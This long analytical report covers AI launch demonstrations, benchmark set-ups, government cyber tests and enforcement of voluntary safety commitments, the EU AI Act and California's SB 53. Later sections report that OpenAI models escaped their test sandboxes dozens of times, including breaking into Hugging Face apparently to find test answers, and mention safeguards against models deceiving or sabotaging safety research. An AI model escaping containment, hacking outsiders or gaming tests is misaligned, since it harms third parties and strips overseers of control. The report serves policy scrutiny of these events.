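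TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes further, but its title overstates the case, since finishing nearly every game took a better model as well as better memory. With its reasoning setting off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than in the standard harness with the setting at its maximum. But when OpenAI gave the older GPT-5.6 Sol similar memory features, its score on the public games rose only from 13.3% to 38.3%. The public games are harder than the hidden ones, though that can hardly account for the whole gap between the two models.

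The publicity was misleading. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. TNW concedes that its own launch coverage did the same. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months. That eightfold rise is still very large, but smaller than the nearly thirteenfold rise the headlines implied.

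OpenAI had launched a model with two scores before. In December 2024 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 model on an earlier benchmark, using two levels of computing power at OpenAI's direction. The model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used 172 times as much computing power (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

Outsiders can check a good deal of this. ARC Prize chooses the games, keeps the scoring set hidden, publishes its testing code and posts replays of what each model did. It discloses the donations it accepts from AI companies and promises that sponsors have no say over the results. But other people cannot rerun the hidden games, so confidence in the score depends on ARC Prize's reputation. Companies also choose the audience for a launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts got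 an early look at the model and sceptics did not, though he accepted that it seemed to be a genuine advance.

### A government test

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a test in which AI models tried to break into a simulated company network without human help. AISI built the network, called Zero Energy, to be its hardest yet, and did not plant any way in for the models to find. Its cyber team also reviewed the security of the design, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

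EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its failures are as informative as the successes because they show that a weaker model could not pass, a comparison that a film of a robot folding a shirt does not provide.

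Twelve successes in 12 attempts support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the model would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, since AISI tried one network 12 times. The test also had conditions that a headline can easily lose:

- The models ran with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, so the results do not describe what the public versions would do, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes.
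- Nobody was defending the network while the models worked.
- A set-up error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

The lack of defenders and the head start make the result look stronger than it would be against a company with an alert security team. Switching off the safeguards was more defensible, because a government wants to know what a model could do if somebody stole it or bypassed its restrictions, which a test with the safeguards on would not show. But testing without safeguards requires the developer's cooperation, so a company can influence which of its models an institute can examine.

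Irregular, another outside assessor, reached a more limited conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently discover and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results may well be compatible, because a network can be much better protected than most and still be less secure than Irregular's hardest targets. A company that stages a demonstration usually knows how it will end, but AISI had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

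### Results that carry their own proof

The audience hardly needs to trust the company for a few kinds of result. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that all the short conditions in a list hold. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but all of them still took 2ᶜⁿ time for some constant c above zero, and the hypothesis was that no method could do better. Refuting it requires a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, together with a proof that the method works.

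OpenAI published its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step against a small set of logical rules. Sceptics can run the checker themselves. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem, but this takes an expert far less time than checking the argument. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

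Showing only successes ruins a film as evidence of reliability, but it doesn't make a proof less valid. If OpenAI's model had failed at a thousand other problems that week, its disproof of the hypothesis would still hold. Those failures would matter for predicting whether the model will solve the next problem, which the proof alone cannot show. A proof also doesn't show how the company obtained it. Anthropic says an internal model found the central algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Anyone can check the mathematics, but readers have only Anthropic's word that there was no human input.

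On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Publishing the mathematics would have let every cryptographer check the claim, but it might also have helped attackers.

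Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, which in this case is fairly strong. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which has no AI model to sell, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). But its confirmation may not be fully independent, because the companies had gone first to the American government, which then briefed the agency. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027, and they probably would not take on that much work only for publicity.

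A company that can break a cipher can sometimes prove it without revealing the method, by publishing the answer to a public challenge. Publishing it would still reveal which cipher is weak, and the companies evidently did not want to disclose even that.

### What people infer from one success

Even an honest demonstration shows a model doing one thing, and the audience has to guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied almost 19,000 such guesses across 79 kinds of task. Participants saw whether a person or an AI model had answered one question correctly, then predicted whether the same person or model would get a different question right.

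People were worse at judging from one answer what else the answerer could do when the answer came from a model than when it came from a human. That is understandable, because people learn from experience which abilities go together in other people. Someone who can solve a university physics problem can nearly always do long division, because people learn division on the way to physics. Such patterns often fail for models. Vafa and his colleagues found that, where mistakes are costly, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because people trusted it with questions that it unexpectedly got wrong.

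Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge a model by how hard its task would be for a human. They treat success at tasks people find difficult as strong evidence of general ability and failure at easy ones as strong evidence of incompetence, although neither necessarily predicts how the model will do overall. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, an unhelpful answer reduced trust in the chatbot more if it was unlike what a person would have written.

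This gives a company a reason to film its model doing something that people find hard, whether or not the task is hard for the model. It also fits what happened at Answer.AI, where Devin built a planet tracker from instructions sent by phone but got stuck collecting a list of 25 papers from a website. Husain and his colleagues could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work. The same habit leads people to underestimate a model when a clip of it failing an easy puzzle spreads online.

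Both studies date from 2024. Many more people have used these models since then and may have learned better. Neither study tested promotional films, so applying their findings to company launches requires a further inference, though a small one.

### The forecasting record

Anyone who discounted whatever AI companies showed after Gemini, Devin and Optimus would have misjudged where the technology was heading. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

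Todd had been more bullish than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was still far too low. He predicted that models would reach 32% by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Benchmark scores can depend on the set-up, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, but revenue is harder to stage. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July.

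A demonstration can mislead people about what a product does now even when forecasts of what it will do later prove too low. Olson's article established that Gemini could not chat about live video in the way Google had shown in December 2023, but it gave very little indication of what Gemini would do in 2025. Husain and his colleagues concluded that excitement and company valuations had little to do with real-world usefulness. That was a fair judgment of the version of Devin they tested but a poor guide to the version Citi later bought. Physical machines, such as Amazon's drones, have often taken much longer to match their demonstration videos.

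In March 2024, the score on SWE-bench had just risen from 1.96% to 13.86%. That rise was better evidence of where coding agents were going than either Cognition's film or Brown's criticism of it.

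## AI model releases under promises and laws without fines

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but outsiders mostly depend on the developer's own documents to learn whether it looked for dangers before a release. These documents are the developer's safety framework and the model's system card or model card. For most of 2025, developers published them mainly because they had promised to. The promises, like the Nevada permit rules that Otto ignored, carried no penalty.

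### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu among them. Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI also signed, and later additions brought the total to 20.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main duties. Signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

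The wording left companies a good deal of room. Each company set its own thresholds and had to test before and during training only "as appropriate". The promise covered only frontier models, defined as those that matched or exceeded the most advanced models. Companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They could also change their approach as the science developed, if they explained the change publicly. The text gave no date for publishing a model's test results.

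The promise to publish a framework did have a deadline, so anyone could check whether companies had kept it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which appeared nine months after the Paris summit, reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. The commitments gave nobody the power to act against them.

### Four disputes in 2025

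Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card and opened it to free users within days. A Google product director told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that the company had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called the documentation meagre. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

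Google's distinction between testing a model and publishing the results is fair, and a late model card does not show that the tests were late. But the commitments contained no exception for experimental releases, and people could use the model for three weeks before they could read anything about its risks.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April, at first only for software developers, and published no system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing safety testing. OpenAI had an arguable case under the Seoul definition, because its o3 model, released two days later, was better at reasoning. But any company with a stronger model in reserve could use the same argument to exempt the one it is selling. In May, when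 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it also opened a web page with safety test results for its models.

xAI had published a draft framework at the Paris summit on 10 February. The draft covered only future models that were not yet in development, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed with no new version. xAI published it on 20 August, 102 days late.

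On 9 July, xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card. The day before, the Grok chatbot on X had posted praise of Hitler. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. Both worked for competitors, and Marks said the other companies' release practices had problems too. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Five days after the launch, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

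The Grok 4 card came out on 20 August, the same day as the framework. xAI's limit for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The card reported 43%. Since xAI published the limit and the result together, outsiders cannot tell whether it set the limit before it had the result.

### Breaches, late documents and rewritten promises

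Critics called all of these broken promises, but a company can fall short in different ways. It commits an open breach if it fails to do something that a rule or promise requires on any plausible reading. If it publishes a late or thin document, outsiders eventually get some of what they were owed, and the dispute is over how much and how soon. If it rewrites its promise, its later conduct may comply fully with the new text.

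| Case | Document | Delay | What kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Seoul signatories | Safety framework due February 2025 | At least nine months | Open breach |
| xAI's revised framework | Due 10 May 2025 | 102 days | Open breach of its own deadline |
| Grok 4 | Model card | 42 days after launch | Late document |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model card | 22 days after launch | Late document, and thin at first |
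| GPT-4.1 | No separate system card | None published | Depends on the meaning of "frontier" |

The clearest examples of companies rewriting their frameworks came from those that did publish them. On 15 April 2025, the day after it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the rival. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by technically sophisticated employees. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, objected to the weakening and its timing.

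The developers can defend this kind of change. They wrote the first frameworks before anyone had much experience applying them, and some early requirements were probably unworkable or aimed at the wrong risks. A company that could never revise its framework would have a strong reason to promise very little. The Seoul text provided for revisions, and both companies published theirs. On this view, the critics treat a statement of intent as a contract and punish the companies that wrote down the most.

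That is a good argument for allowing revisions in general. It is weaker when a company loosens a requirement days before it would have had to meet it, because a company that found the requirement inconvenient would do the same. The companies also interpreted their own promises, usually after a release and in their own favour. The Seoul signatories had not created an outside body to decide what "frontier" or "as appropriate" meant. Such a body could have settled the GPT-4.1 dispute quickly.

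### Scoring the promises

Scoring all the companies on the same questions is a better way to judge them than looking at individual disputes, which attract attention because somebody complained. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, which they made to the American government between July 2023 and July 2024. It counted only behaviour that the companies had disclosed publicly.

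The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, and none scored below 66%. The average for all 16 companies was a little over 50%, so the other ten averaged about 40%. The Forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies comply, which may explain some of the gap. Companies with good documentation may also be more likely to join.

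The rubric counted only public disclosures, so a company that protected its models well but said nothing about it would score zero for security. The scores are therefore better evidence of what outsiders could verify than of how safely the companies behaved. They do suggest that most companies at least partly keep a promise even when there is no penalty for breaking it.

### Europe's year without fines

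On 2 August 2025 the European Union turned some of these promises into law. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which the European Commission defines as those trained with more than 10²³ calculations and able to generate language (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) sets out what their developers must do:

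- keep technical documentation of the model
- give usage information to companies that build on it
- adopt a copyright policy that respects opt-outs from data-mining
- publish a summary of the training data, using an official template

Developers of the most advanced models must also tell the Commission about them, assess and reduce any "systemic" risks, such as loss of control over the model, and report serious incidents. But the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026.

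A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gave developers one way to show they complied with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Neither refusal was a breach, because a developer may comply in another way but must then show the Commission how.

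The duty to publish a training-data summary is the easiest to check from outside, because the summary has to be public. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, drew up 242 measures of how complete, clear and useful a summary is. They searched exhaustively for summaries and found five as of 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models since the Commission published its template for the summaries in July 2025.

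Some developers probably broke no law by not publishing a summary. They have until August 2027 to publish one for models that were on the market before the duty began, and a company might argue that an update to such a model is not a new model. But this is unlikely to cover every major developer. Publishing a summary also invites copyright claims, so developers had a good reason to wait while there was no fine for doing so.

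In October 2025 a Dutch privacy inquiry into chatbots' election advice also appeared to expose early violations by OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, according to *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In the months before the powers began, officials who wanted to examine a model had to ask companies for access. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos worried European officials because of its hacking abilities, declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman responded that from August it would ensure it got access if needed, IAPP reports. Anthropic did offer the cybersecurity agency access to the model, according to Pisonero Hernández.

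The clearest breach followed an incident in May 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not submit the incident report the Act required, and that Brussels has admitted this.

Officials had better information about the incidents disclosed in July, when OpenAI and then Anthropic said that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's hack from a company blog post. But according to Euronext, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had briefed them before going public. The officials had an interest in appearing well informed, but they would also have known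 whether they had been briefed.

As in Nevada, the regulator's inaction during that year revealed little about its resolve, but here everyone knew when penalties would start. A developer whose summary was missing in January 2026 could avoid the risk of a fine by publishing it before August.

### What the Commission can do now

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Another regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission appoints outside experts to test models and how a developer can respond to the Commission's findings before it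 imposes a fine (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

The maximum fine is €15 million for developers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover above that. If a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could add 1% to a year's revenue by skipping a duty, it would gain €200 million and risk €600 million, so skipping pays unless the chance of the maximum fine is above one in three. A developer with a turnover of €100 million would gain €1 million from the same 1% increase and risk €15 million, so a chance above one in 15 would deter it. The Act's fines are therefore harder on small companies than on the largest ones.

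Losing the EU market could cost a developer more than a fine. If the larger company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a withdrawal that stopped all its sales there would cost it about €330 million a month, so two months would cost more than the maximum fine. California's suspension of Cruise's permits hurt the company more than its fines did, for much the same reason. A withdrawal would also hurt the developer's customers, who might well complain.

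The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who represents developers before it, describes the Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including the training-data summary. Leading developers received separate questions about security, according to Nemko Digital. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

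These requests come before any formal investigation, and by December the Commission had announced neither an investigation nor a fine under the new powers. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and says it will use its other powers if dialogue is not enough. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said the requests were a necessary first step but would not enforce the Act on their own.

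The Office is small for the job. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 on compliance and 38 on safety, and that the Commission had proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. The Office also has to consider how the US government might react. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

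Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The chain-store model supports her prediction. The first six months end in early February 2027.

### The planned investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their July incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

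On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market, so it is unclear how the Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

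The Commission maintains that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's reading fits better with a duty to guard against loss of control, since a model can escape before anyone sells it. But the exemption is still in the text, and a court may give it more weight than the Commission does. The exemption would probably help a company least if the model being tested was already on sale.

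If the Commission drops the cases, rivals won't know whether it lacked the power or the will to pursue them, whereas a court ruling that the exemption covers the incidents would at least show lawmakers what they need to change. Investigating the incidents could also discourage disclosure, because both companies disclosed them themselves. A developer that saw them punished might disclose less, unless the Commission is at least as strict with companies that fail to report. OpenAI's missing report on RubyGems would be an obvious first case.

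Even a successful case might not change much inside the companies. Harshvardhan Pandit, one of the researchers who searched for the training-data summaries, told Soares that a developer can respond to a market restriction by saying it has shut the model down and switched to another. He suggested that regulators could instead require measures such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

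An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out a more general weakness. The most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, as they do for American car makers under self-certification. The letter's signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a developer used and what its tests found. The AI Office now has the legal power to check them, but checking a frontier model takes specialists, and the Office has 38 people working on safety.

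## California's frontier AI law and OpenAI in 2026

California could penalize developers for breaking their safety promises seven months before the European Union could fine anyone. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can sue a company that breaks its own framework. The first dispute under the law arose within six weeks, over an OpenAI coding model. In July, OpenAI's agents accidentally broke into another company's systems, but the law's incident provisions did not cover the break-in.

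### What SB 53 requires

The act, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a thousand times the European threshold for a general-purpose model. Its heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must:

- publish a framework that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what safeguards they apply, and comply with it
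- publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than the release of each new model
- report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their framework
- send the same office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which stay confidential

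A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The act lists topics that the framework must cover, such as outside testing and the risk that a model evades oversight, but each company sets its own thresholds and safeguards. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

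The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for it. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and one with $20 billion takes it in in 26 minutes. The act does not say how to count violations, so a long or repeated breach could cost more than $1 million.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

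OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). In that framework, OpenAI promises not to release a high-risk model without safeguards.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked xAI's missed deadline, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of the safeguards it had promised. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes these as safeguards meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did have measures against people misusing the model for hacking, including automated monitoring and restricted access to its most advanced abilities, but the complaint did not concern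 these.

OpenAI answered that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the extra safeguards. It wrote in the model's system card that they are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded that the model lacked that ability. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

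For this defence to work, OpenAI must be right that the framework requires the safeguards only for models with both a high cyber rating and long-range autonomy, and that its model lacks that autonomy. If it is wrong on either point and the safeguards were in fact missing, its critics' case holds.

OpenAI conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had meant the system card to clarify the wording. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The timing also weakens OpenAI's position, because OpenAI published the clarification alongside the model whose release it excused. OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem by amending the framework first, as the law allows.

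OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) advertises the new model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This is not quite long-range autonomy, since the card also describes a user steering the model as it works, but it is close enough that OpenAI's internal finding needed more public evidence than the company gave.

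SB 53 has an exception for company statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. On a plain reading, the exception protects what a company says about its framework but does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. An honest misreading might still reduce the penalty, which depends on severity.

Neither a court nor the attorney general has found that OpenAI violated the law, so the breach remains alleged. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and by early December it had announced no case over the release. Its silence is weak evidence of leniency, because rivals cannot tell whether the office accepted OpenAI's reading, thought the matter too small to pursue, or was still looking at it.

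Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. But punishing companies for loosely worded plans could encourage them to write vaguer ones. The state could reduce that risk by explaining how it interprets unclear promises, but so far it has not.

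### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual cyber safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI did not intend this, so the incident was neither a staged demonstration nor a deliberate breach of a rule.

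Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced days later that its models had carried it out. SB 53 did not require either company to disclose the intrusion, because the act's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to cover it.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July incident |
|---|---|
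| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury | No reported theft of weights, and nobody hurt |
| Harm on the scale of a catastrophe | Nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but nobody hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Arguable |

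The act's exclusion for evaluations applies only to its fourth category and covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking. The fourth category might apply if the agents hid what they were doing. However, exploiting a software flaw to escape the sandbox is not obviously deception, and the act also requires evidence of a higher catastrophic risk.

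OpenAI had no clear duty to report, so it faced no penalty for not reporting. The law's other penalties would apply only if OpenAI had broken its framework or misled people about it, which an outsider would struggle to establish. OpenAI may have told the state something in its regular summaries of internal risk, but the public has no right to see them.

The disclosure rules gave the public no information about the incident, which it learned of because the victim noticed. KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that decided not to mention it. Four months later, California's lawyers had a partial answer, because OpenAI had admitted to them that its models escaped over 80 times during testing. That count may include small escapes as well as serious attacks.

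### Officials turn to older laws

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to Altman on 3 August. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, including those about earlier escapes, and to protect staff who reported wrongdoing. None of their states had a frontier AI law in force that covered the incident, so they cited consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes that OpenAI "may have violated".

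The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that the testing was safe. Developers use such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and OpenAI's framework depends on them, so stopping would have carried its own risk. The attorneys general had a better case for demanding proof that the test environment was secure. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

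California had power over OpenAI beyond SB 53. In 2025 the company needed approval for its corporate restructuring from the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who gave it in return for a binding agreement that applies only to OpenAI. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, the agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

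Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

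The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets the state act against dangers to the community at large. It does not cite SB 53 or the 2025 agreement, but some allegations, such as the claim that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, resemble SB 53 violations.

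Bonta may have relied on older laws because SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, and he wants a court order to make OpenAI change how it tests as well. The older laws also do not require him to show a catastrophic risk. He could still use them because companies keep their duties under other laws when SB 53 applies.

OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The objection has some merit. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, and Bonta had said in September that his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has also testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems or on instructions in prompts to keep test models under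 control (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

But a common problem does not excuse poor containment, and OpenAI's alleged failure to cooperate would be a reason to sue it first. The complaint gives only one side's account, and no court has ruled on it.

Like the planned European investigations, the suit may discourage other companies from disclosing incidents. But Hugging Face had already published its account and reported the intrusion to the FBI, so OpenAI's role might well have become public anyway.

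### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, between the states' letter and Bonta's formal investigation, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the act to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company strongly opposed an earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and did not support SB 53 until he signed it.

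One reading is that OpenAI was sincere and the incident changed its mind, because its executives had seen their own models attack a stranger and the state's law had not applied. Another is that OpenAI, which was under investigation, wanted to look responsible and could gain from a rule that bound rivals who had disclosed nothing. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider noted that OpenAI could also tell people its unreleased models were frighteningly good at hacking and take credit for slowing them down.

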